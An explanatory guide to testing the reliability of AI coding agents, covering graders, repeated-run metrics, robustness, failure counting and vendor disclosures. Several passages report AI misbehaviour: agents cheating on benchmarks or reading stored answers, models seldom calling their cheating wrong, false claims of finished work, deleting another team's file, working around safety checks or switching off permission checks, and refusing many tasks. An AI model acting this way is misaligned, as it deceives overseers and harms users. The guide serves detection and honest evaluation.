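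The tester should then check that the grader rejects wrong solutions. An engineer can create these by removing part of a correct repair, or by writing one that handles only the exact example in the ticket. If the grader passes many of them, the buyer needs to add tests before running the agent, because adding them afterwards may lead to arguments about which ones are fair.

People should review a sample of the agent's patches without knowing whether the grader passed them. Mixing in human repairs keeps reviewers from judging the agent's patches more harshly or gently than a person's. Suppose the grader passed 170 of 200 tickets, matching the vendor's 85%. Reviewers examine 50 randomly chosen passes and all 30 failures, and find 8 wrong repairs among the passes and 6 correct ones among the failures. If all 170 passes have the same error rate as the sample, 16%, the agent resolved about 143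 of them. Adding the 6 that the grader failed by mistake gives 149 out of 200, or about 74%. Because reviewers saw only 50 passes, the true rate for these tickets could be anywhere from about 64% to 81%. Reviewing all 170 would remove that uncertainty. Reviewers can also make mistakes, so two of them should judge each patch separately.

The sample has to include passes. A vendor will usually review its agent's failures and point out any that the tests rejected unfairly, which is reasonable. But if nobody checks the passes for mistakes, corrections can only raise the score. In this example, correcting only the 6 unfair failures would raise the rate from 85% to 88%, when the best estimate is 74%.

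Whoever reads the logs for copied fixes should also look for other kinds of cheating, starting with odd results. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that seem easy but that every agent fails, since these may be impossible, and for agents that succeed only on hard tasks, since these may have found a shortcut. A language model can read the remaining logs. The UK's AI Security Institute uses one to read each run's full record of reasoning and actions. It tests the model on cases of cheating that people have already found, to estimate how many the model misses, and treats the resulting rates of cheating as lower bounds.

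Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the log. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models in the UK institute's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

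## Success on average, on every run and under changed conditions

Even a perfect grader shows only what happened on one run. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can fix a bug on one run and fail on the next. A single run also doesn't show what happens when somebody words a ticket differently or a tool changes.

### At least one success or success every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

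pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 70% of runs has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% and a pass^3 of 0.7³ = 34.3%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number. Pass@3 is the right measure if a developer looks at three patches and can recognise a good one, and pass^3 is the right measure if the agent has to do the same job on three nights with nobody checking.

The tester doesn't know p, but can run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimates are then:

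pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so n must be at least k. Suppose an agent succeeds on three of five runs. Those five runs contain ten pairs. Nine pairs include at least one success and three have two successes, so the estimates are 90% for pass@2 and 30% for pass^2.

Putting c/n in place of p in the simpler formulas makes pass^k too high on average. For example, if an agent solves a task half the time, its true pass^2 is 25%. A tester who runs the task twice will see two successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and none a quarter of the time. Squaring c/n gives 100%, 25% and 0% in these cases, which averages 37.5%. Calculating the share of pairs in which both runs succeed gives 100%, 0% and 0%, which averages the correct 25%.

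### Two agents that both average 80%

Suppose agent A always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves each task 80% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with outcome consistency, the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

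| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per run | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent A is narrowly reliable, and agent B is unreliable everywhere. With one run per ticket, both would resolve about 160 of 200 tickets, so the tester could not tell them apart. A second run of each ticket would reveal the difference, because A would succeed and fail on exactly the same tickets as before, while B's two results would differ on about 64 of the 200.

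Retrying a failed ticket is pointless with A but nearly always works with B within a few attempts, provided there is a way to recognise a good repair. If A's solvable tickets share a feature that people can see in advance, such as steps to reproduce the fault, the vendor can limit its claim to those tickets and the claim will hold. Narrowing the scope would not make B more reliable. The claim that agents are reliable only on narrow tasks therefore fits A but not B, although both have the same score.

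A's advantage depends on knowing in advance which tickets it can solve. Otherwise, a new ticket is as likely to fail with A as with B. For the same reason, both agents have a 17% chance of getting through eight different tickets without a failure if the tickets arrive at random. Pass^8 does not measure this chance.

Most real agents will fall somewhere between A and B. Suppose a tester runs an agent five times on each of 100 tickets and gets these results:

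| Successes in five runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tickets | 62 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The average is again 80%, with a pass@5 of 91% and a pass^5 of 62%. A sensible next step is to look for what the 62 tickets that passed on all five runs have in common. Some of them will have passed by luck, since even agent B would succeed on all five runs for about 33 of 100 tickets. The tester should therefore check any resulting rule on new tickets.

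Outcome consistency for this table is 0.78 if the tester uses each ticket's observed success rate as p. With few runs, this method overstates consistency, because a short series often looks more uniform than the agent is. Over five runs per task, B would score 0.49 on average instead of its true 0.36. To avoid this, the tester can take all pairs of runs on the same ticket, find the share in which one run succeeded and the other failed, and subtract twice that share from 1. This gives 0.73 for the table above.

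### Reworded tickets, new formats and broken tools

To measure how much an agent depends on the test conditions, a tester changes something that should not matter and runs the same tasks again. Repeated runs under identical conditions can't show this. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate under the new conditions by the original rate and cap the result at 1, so an agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

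To test sensitivity to wording, they had GPT-4o write five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Rewording can accidentally change the task. In one of their examples, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In a reworded version, the task is to find the population of Paris, which removes part of the agent's work. A reworded bug ticket could also omit the step that triggers the fault. Somebody should compare each new version with the original before the test.

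Another test changes the format of the agent's tools and data. A database might return the same fields in a different order, write dates as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15", or rename a parameter. An agent that relied on the position of a field would read the wrong one.

In the third test, Rabanser and colleagues put software between the agent and its tools that disrupts 20% of calls, for example with a timeout or a server error. According to their published pseudocode, the software then retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries, so only about 2% of all calls end in a failure that the agent has to deal with. An agent that makes 20 calls per run would meet at least one such failure in about 35% of its runs.

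Most models in the Princeton study lost little accuracy from faults or changed formats, but some were much more sensitive to wording than others. Language models without tools are also sensitive to wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models changed some of their answers when benchmark questions were paraphrased, and that the more consistent models often had low accuracy.

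Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They tested GPT-5-mini in the Codex harness and Kimi-K2 in the OpenHands harness on SWE-bench Verified and on data transformation and function calling benchmarks. When they reworded the instructions or added irrelevant text, pairs of runs still had the same outcome about 75% to 90% of the time. Two runs of Agent B would have the same outcome only 68% of the time even without rewording, so ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the remaining disagreement.

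Changes to the environment lowered success rates far more. In one test, the agent had to fetch the bug report from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Kimi-K2's success rate on SWE-bench Verified dropped to 25.3%, although the standard error of 16.5 points makes this figure very rough. In the function-calling benchmark, switching the required format from JSON to XML cut Kimi-K2's success rate to 0.1%. The model kept writing XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags, while the same function calls worked in JSON.

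The two studies' results probably differ because they changed different things. An agent can usually read reordered fields without trouble, but writing in an unfamiliar format or fetching a ticket from a new system takes other skills. The models and tasks also differed, so a buyer can't use either study to predict which changes will break a particular agent.

Raj and colleagues recommend tests that resemble real working conditions. A buyer can look through the past year's records for disruptions and recreate them. If the ticket tracker renamed a field twice and the test server went down every other week, those events make better tests than randomly renamed variables. The tester should make one change at a time so that it's clear which change caused a failure.

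The tester also needs several runs under both the old and the new conditions. If the agent resolves a ticket on five of five runs with the original wording and on one of five with the new wording, the wording is the likely cause. With one run of each, B would give different results on about a third of the tickets even if the wording had no effect. Comparing total success rates reduces this noise, but it hides cases where the agent starts resolving some tickets and stops resolving others.

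### Testing again after an update

A vendor may replace the model, edit a prompt or add a tool after the buyer finishes testing. Even if the vendor changes nothing, the model's provider may update the model, or the buyer may upgrade its own software. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests at regular intervals and as part of releasing updates, since even a small edit to a prompt can change how an agent behaves.

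A buyer can keep 50 tickets with a stored copy of the code for each, run the agent five times on every ticket before and after an update, and compare the results ticket by ticket. Suppose the average rises from 80% to 82%, but four tickets that used to succeed on all five runs now fail on all five. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if the agent's true success rate on a ticket had stayed the same, it would go from five successes to five failures at most about once in a thousand times. The update has probably broken something that doesn't show in the average.

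A few of the five-run sets should use reworded tickets or injected faults, because an update can make the agent more fragile without changing its ordinary success rate. The buyer should also keep the 50 tickets separate from the held-out tickets used to measure the main success rate, because the 50 become development tasks once the vendor repairs the agent in response to them. The buyer can still use them to catch old faults that return.

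### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues used these methods to find out whether agents had become more reliable as they became more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The team tested the models on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, whose questions require an agent to search the web, read files or run code, often in many steps. The second was τ-bench, the benchmark of customer-service conversations, from which the team used 26 airline tasks after excluding 24 with known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, and then again with reworded instructions, changed formats and injected faults. The team turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words where possible, but small differences in the servers' calculations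 still made some runs differ.

The study divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in total:

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives rewording, new formats and faults |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
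| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this could do |

The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

Over 24 months, accuracy rose clearly but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. The more structured tasks in τ-bench may make consistent behaviour easier, but Rabanser and colleagues note that the difficulty of the benchmarks or the way they ran the tests may also have contributed. The difference between the two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence on its own that agents are more reliable on narrow tasks.

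Models that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

Recent models broke rules less often than earlier ones. On τ-bench, the most frequent violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is easy to miss in a success rate and expensive for the airline.

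Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, shows overall reliability ranging from 0.69 to 0.87 and accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0%. These scales are hard to compare because an agent can get a high reliability score by failing consistently. The least accurate agent, for example, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the others. Small gains in reliability score can therefore accompany a large improvement in how often an agent succeeds on every run, so a buyer should read the two scores together.

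Anyone who uses an agent like A needs some way to recognise the tickets it will fail on. To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each run how confident they were that they had succeeded. Stated confidence matched the average success rate much better in recent models than in older ones, but it was less useful for telling successful runs from failed ones. When one successful run was compared with one failed run, the best agent on the dashboard was more confident about the successful one in 75% of cases and the worst in 54%, while guessing would give 50%. The agents were asked after they had done the work, so a buyer who wants to divide tickets in advance would have to test whether the agent can judge them beforehand.

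Two of the team's corrections show how mistakes in a test can distort a measure of consistency. The original formula for outcome consistency scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. Figures from early versions of the paper are therefore too low. The team also found that the GAIA harness lacked a component for reading some spreadsheets, so agents failed every task with such a file, and those failures would have counted as perfectly consistent behaviour.

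In the same audit, the team closed several routes to the GAIA answers. The harness stored the correct answer in a folder the agent could open, and some agents went directly to websites with copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answer every time also appears consistent, so log checks are needed when measuring consistency as well as average success.

The study has other limits. Neither benchmark tests software engineering, so the results may not apply to maintenance tickets. Each benchmark was run with only one harness, and a different one could have changed the results, as it did by a large amount on ARC-AGI-3. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for almost four points of accuracy. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes.

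The models tested are also no longer the newest. In late November 2026, the latest on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from the first half of the year. The dashboard had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Princeton University reports that the four listed models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

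### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, tests newer models on questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on every repeated attempt.

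The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the families. The best model was GPT-6.2 Astra, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The top five models answered every question correctly at least once in four attempts. About 3% of their answers were wrong, all in the roughly 14% of families that they failed, so within those families they were wrong about a fifth of the time. If each family requires 16 correct answers, four for each variant, the models would have failed nearly 40% of the families had their mistakes been spread evenly. They behaved like a mixture of A and B, with perfect results on most families and unsteady results on a few.

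Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how models do on easy questions in general. More than half of the questions include an image, and misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. An agent that works with code and written tickets may therefore have fewer such lapses, while one that operates a web page from screenshots could have many.

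The questions also need only a single answer, without tools or a harness. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 96% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will fail more than half of all 17-step tasks. At 98%, the same is true of 35-step tasks. Real agents often notice an error and try again, so these figures are a worst case for steps that fail independently.

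### Whether more capable agents become reliable anyway

Consistency needs to be measured separately from accuracy while agents still fail some of the time, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as A and B. An agent that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent, so there would be no need to measure its consistency separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but say that current agents are far from always succeeding.

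How far the objection holds can be worked out. Among all agents with the same average success rate, the one that spreads its failures evenly over all tasks, as B does, has the lowest pass^k. This sets a minimum:

| Average success per run | Lowest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

An agent with an average success rate of 99% or above has little room to be inconsistent, but one that averages 80% could have a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task) anywhere from 17% to 80%.

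Some of the evidence supports the objection. On Humanity's First Exam, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 80.1 points for one model to 7.6 for the best. On the Princeton dashboard, the four most accurate agents also have the highest outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87. The link between accuracy and consistency is partly arithmetic, because an agent with 80% accuracy can't score below 0.36 for consistency, while one with 50% accuracy can score zero.

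Whether agents have reached the safe range depends on the work. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 office chores such as reconciling expenses and sorting files. The best of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5%, so its pass^8 could be anywhere from 2% to 62.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% on the revised public set of SWE-bench Pro, so its pass^8 there is at least 93% and repeated runs would add little. But the same model scored only 38.8% on Real-SWE, which uses private company code, so buyers can't assume that an agent will be in the safe range on their own tickets.

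High accuracy also guarantees little about conditions the test left out. An agent could succeed on 99% of carefully written tickets and still fail on hurried ones. Testing on a random sample of the buyer's real tickets reduces this problem, because the sample includes customers' typos and missing details. If the agent resolves 99% of such a sample, separate rewording tests are probably unnecessary. The buyer would still need to test for changes that have not happened yet, such as the next version of its ticket tracker.

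## How to count and report failures

Every success rate is one count divided by another, and a vendor can raise the rate by leaving failures out of the second count. Suppose an agent receives 100 tickets, hands 40 of them back and attempts the other 60, of which it resolves 57. It has succeeded on 95% of its attempts but only 57% of the tickets. Coverage, the share of all eligible tasks that the agent attempts and does not decline or hand over, connects the two figures. It is 60% here, and

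success on all tickets = coverage × success on attempts

A buyer who sees only the 95% can't work out either of the other two numbers.

Handing a ticket back can be the right decision. Suppose a second agent attempts all 100 tickets, resolves 70 and gets 30 wrong. If an engineer needs two hours to fix a ticket by hand and eight hours to find, undo and redo a wrong repair, the first agent, which handed back 40 tickets and got 3 wrong, leaves 104 hours of work (40 × 2 + 3 × 8). The second leaves 240 (30 × 8). The engineers could have done all 100 tickets themselves in 200 hours, so the second agent is worse than no agent. It beats the first only if a wrong repair takes less than about three hours to correct.

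Models differ in how readily they decline to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains from factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It therefore gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Although the net scores of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 are nearly the same, a buyer for whom wrong answers do serious harm might well prefer Mythos 5.

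### Timeouts, crashes and other awkward runs

The denominator can also change a comparison between agents. nilenso's *Reference Tables*, an analysis of runs on SWE-bench Pro, reports how often each model submitted a patch. GPT-5 submitted no patch on 107 of 730 tasks because an error stopped it first.

| Model | Tasks | Patches handed in | Resolved | Share of all tasks | Share of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
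| Claude 4.5 | 730 | 718 | 319 | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 730 | 623 | 265 | 36.3% | 42.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 730 | 713 | 259 | 35.5% | 36.3% |

GPT-5's failure rate is the same as GLM-4.5's when measured across all tasks, but close to Claude 4.5's when measured only across the patches each model produced. The rate across all tasks is the right one for a customer, because their ticket stays open whether the patch is wrong or missing.

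A run that reaches its time limit is a failure unless the agent leaves a patch that passes. The limit can decide the result, as on Terminal-Bench, so it should match the one customers will have. In tests by the security company Endor Labs, GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness hit the time cap 29 times, while Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code never did. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra succeeded at 39.0% of a set of recent hacking tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5%. According to a footnote, a 300-turn limit held Sol back, and it reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

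A crash of the agent, or of the service that runs its model, also counts as a failure. The tester can exclude and repeat runs interrupted by something unrelated, such as a power cut at the tester's office, under a rule written beforehand. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks detect interruptions in outside services and stop the test, which makes sense for measuring what a model can do. But a buyer who wants to know how many tickets the agent will finish by morning should count the outage as a failure, since customers will have outages too.

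Automatic retries count as part of the same run if the agent stays within its budget and doesn't learn the grader's verdict between attempts. Counting other retries this way can greatly reduce the reported failure rate. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without its source code, Astra failed 12.0% of the tasks in a single attempt, but 0.8% when one success in four attempts was enough.

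Declined tasks are harder to count when another model takes over. Fable 5.1 refuses many tasks related to biology or cybersecurity, so the independent tester Vals AI let two other Claude models step in after a refusal. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that this happened on 195 of 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The score was 22.9% with the other models' help, and 10.7% when Vals AI counted every assisted task as a failure. Leaving out the assisted tasks would give 28 successes on 67 tasks, or 42%. The 22.9% is the relevant score for a customer who buys Fable 5.1 together with the other models. The 10.7% describes Fable 5.1 alone, and the 42% describes it only on the 26% of tasks where no other model stepped in.

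If an engineer types "look in the billing folder" halfway through a run and the agent then fixes the bug, the engineer has done part of the work, so the ticket counts as unresolved in the success rate. The report needs a separate line for how many tickets people helped resolve and how many minutes they spent.

Some tasks have to be excluded, for example because the old code no longer builds. The tester should choose the exclusions before the runs, or at least without knowing which tickets the agent failed. The report can then show how much the exclusions could change the success rate. If the tester drops 20 of 200 tickets and the agent resolves 153 of the remaining 180, its rate is 85%. With all 200 counted, the rate would be 76.5% if the agent had failed all 20 dropped tickets and 86.5% if it had resolved them all.

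Readers can sometimes detect a changed denominator by arithmetic. In an earlier test, Endor Labs confirmed that Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 38 of 200 tasks and reported that the model produced working code 59.8% of the time. No whole number out of 200 gives 59.8%, so unless Endor Labs averaged several runs, the two figures have different denominators.

### Silent failures and severe failures

A silent failure is a run that the agent reports as successful although the work is wrong or incomplete. Suppose two agents each resolve 85 of 100 tickets. The first reports that it failed on 13 of the other 15, so its owner has 13 tickets to reassign and two silent failures. The second reports all 100 as done, so its owner has to check every ticket to find the 15 failures.

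The most useful denominator for silent failures is the number of runs that the agent reported as successful. Of the first agent's 87 reported successes, 2 were wrong (2.3%), compared with 15% of the second agent's. The tester needs people or independent tests to find these failures, and any grading mistakes will distort the figure. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but a buyer can't tell from a comparison with older models how many tickets the agent will wrongly mark as done.

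The buyer should count severe failures separately because a success rate gives a harmless wrong patch the same weight as a deleted customer database. A run can resolve its ticket and still do severe damage, as when the agent in Gray Swan's storage test freed the space and deleted another team's file. Before the runs, the buyer can write a short list of what counts as severe, such as lost data, an exposed password or a wrong charge. The report should then describe each severe failure, since there will usually be too few for a percentage to be informative.

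A buyer should also ask for the failure rate per ticket, since a low rate per completion can add up over a whole ticket. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety checks or permission controls, or launched helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds for one ticket. If a ticket takes 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% would mean an incident in about 2% of tickets, assuming the incidents were spread evenly. The real rate may be far lower, since Anthropic gives only an upper limit.

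### The uncertainty in 48 out of 50

An agent that resolves 48 of 50 tickets has a success rate of 96%. The simplest formula for a 95% interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 90.6% to 101.4%, which can't be right. The Wilson interval behaves better near 100%. For a measured rate p on n tickets, with z = 1.96, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If an agent succeeds on 48 of 50 tickets, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 86.5% to 98.9%, so its true failure rate could be between 1.1% and 13.5%. If testers repeated the test many times with new tickets, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

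The simple formula fails for a perfect score because it gives an interval of zero width. Vals AI lists one of Fable 5.1's results as 100.00% ± 0.00. However that margin was calculated, it doesn't account for uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark.

The Wilson interval also assumes that the 50 tickets are independent. If they come from ten repositories with five tickets each, they probably aren't. An agent that can't start one repository's tests may fail all five of its tickets for the same reason. The correlation within repositories, ρ, measures how far tickets from one repository share their fate. It is 0 if they are no more alike than tickets from different repositories, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With m tickets per repository, the effective number of tickets is

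n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 50 tickets carry as much information as 50 / 2.2, or about 23, independent tickets, and the interval for 96% widens to about 79% to 99%. Adding more tickets from the same repositories helps little. Ten per repository would be equivalent to 27 independent tickets, and no number per repository would be equivalent to more than 33. Fifty tickets from 50 repositories would be equivalent to 50 independent tickets.

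Nobody knows the correlation in advance, and ten repositories give only a rough estimate of it. An alternative is to resample whole repositories from the results, with replacement, a few thousand times and see how much the success rate varies. This is simple, but with only ten repositories the resulting interval will tend to be too narrow.

### How many clean runs a low failure rate needs

If an agent fails on 1% of tickets, its chance of handling n independent tickets without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. A tester who sees no failures in 299 tickets can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Fifty tickets without a failure support only a limit of about 6%. For larger samples with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tickets gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

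The tester has to set the number of tickets before the test starts. If the agent fails on ticket 120, starting again and waiting for 299 clean tickets in a row would prove much less, because even a worse agent eventually gets a streak that long. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 tickets instead of 299.

High-stakes work requires many more clean runs. The Princeton researchers would want 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for unsupervised work, which takes 2,995 clean runs at the lower end and about 300,000 at the upper end. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $3.26 per task for agents on SWE-bench Verified. At that price, 299 runs cost about $1,000 and 300,000 cost about $1 million. Finding 300,000 independent tickets and a grader that makes almost no mistakes may be harder than finding the money.

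These calculations also help interpret a reported failure rate of zero. A table on OpenAI's launch page reports that Astra circumvented restrictions in 0.00% of cases in an internal test and GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.29%, but it doesn't give the number of cases. A rate of 0.29% is impossible with fewer than 339 cases. If each model faced 339 cases, Sol's rate would reflect a single incident, and Astra's true rate could still be almost 0.9% even if it never failed in the test. With 100,000 cases, the same two rates would be strong evidence of improvement. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sensibly warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

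### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

Running 50 tickets six times each is weaker evidence than running 299 different tickets once. Suppose the agent always fails on tickets about time zones, which make up 3% of the buyer's work. A random sample of 50 tickets has a 22% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, all 300 runs can succeed, and the tester will conclude that the failure rate is below 1% when it is at least 3%. With 299 different tickets, the chance of missing the problem is about one in 9,000.

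The same thing happens with less extreme agents. The uncertainty in an average has two parts, one from the choice of tickets and one from variation between runs on the same ticket. With n tickets and r runs of each, the standard error is

√(B/n + W/(n × r))

where B is the variance of the success rate between tickets and W is the average variance within them. More runs shrink only the second term. The agent in the previous section that averaged 80% over five runs of 100 tickets had a B of about 0.092 and a W of about 0.068. Its standard error was 4.0 points with one run per ticket and 3.2 points with five. Spending the same 500 runs on 500 different tickets would have reduced it to 1.8.

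The five runs make the result more precise for those 100 tickets. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions from which that set might have come. In the example, the 95% margin of error is about 2.3 points for benchmark accuracy and 6.4 points for generalized accuracy. A vendor who prints the smaller margin beside a claim about future tickets overstates the evidence.

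Keller and colleagues tested their methods on 22 language models' results from three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A tester may therefore be sure that one model is better on the benchmark's questions without being sure that it is better on similar questions.

The report also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These statistical models usually give narrower intervals but require more assumptions about the data. They can also show whether more of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs or from differences between questions. The tested AI models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether an argument is valid. Their results on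 each table question were more consistent across runs, but some table questions were much harder than others. More runs per question would therefore help relatively more with the arguments, while adding questions would help relatively more with the tables.

Testers who only want to rank agents can save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga found that keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and preserved the ranking well. But predictions of the agents' actual scores got much worse when the harness changed. This shortcut doesn't help test a reliability claim, because a set without easy or very hard tasks can't give a buyer a failure rate for ordinary work.

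### What vendors disclose

Vendors follow no common standard for counting or reporting failures. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports the best score across all reasoning-effort settings, so a customer who uses the default setting may get less. The tables give no uncertainty intervals and omit the number of runs for most scores. The footnotes disclose that OpenAI lifted a six-hour limit on one benchmark, used a research setup that may differ from the product, and left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three science benchmarks because they refuse most of the questions. On a health benchmark, OpenAI instead let another Claude model answer when Fable 5.1 refused. Either way of handling refusals is defensible,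 but OpenAI discloses them only in the footnotes.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 identifies which version each test used. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but generally took rivals' scores from their own publications or public leaderboards, so many comparisons involve different harnesses. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic normally averaged five trials at maximum effort, and that another model took over in 20.9% of the Terminal-Bench trials after a refusal. Anthropic has also published some standard errors. Vellum quotes errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for a benchmark of scientific work on which Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is far too large to be due to chance, but Fable 5's 2.3-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance.

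Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from earlier in 2026, specifies single attempts with default sampling settings and no voting between answers, and it averages several trials on smaller benchmarks. The resulting scores are closer to what a customer gets than the best score across several settings would be. Google takes most of the scores for competing models from the companies that make them.

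Product announcements often omit the denominator. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with a list of achievements that includes three working electronic devices and two solved problems in black-hole physics. These results are impressive, but without the number of attempts, they show only that the model can succeed at least once, not how often it does. CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026), by a company that sells automated code review, leads with relative gains, reporting that Astra caught about 4% more known bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean an increase from 25 bugs in 100 to 26, or from 75 to 78.

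Some independent testers disclose more. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* states its harness, its limit of 100 minutes per task, the memory and processors of its machines, and the repairs made to the test software. It measured GPT-5.4 at 54.7% in OpenAI's harness, three points below OpenAI's own figure, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 56.7% in a simple common harness, three points above Anthropic's. A gap between a tester's score and the vendor's therefore doesn't always mean that the vendor exaggerated. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) prints error margins of about six points beside each score. With those margins, Fable 5's lead is clear, at 65.5% against 45.3%, but the order of the next four models is uncertain. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of tasks, the number of repeats and the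 scoring rule for each benchmark. It counts a task in one set of 80 as solved only if all five runs succeed, but scores another set of 1,117 tasks by averaging single runs.

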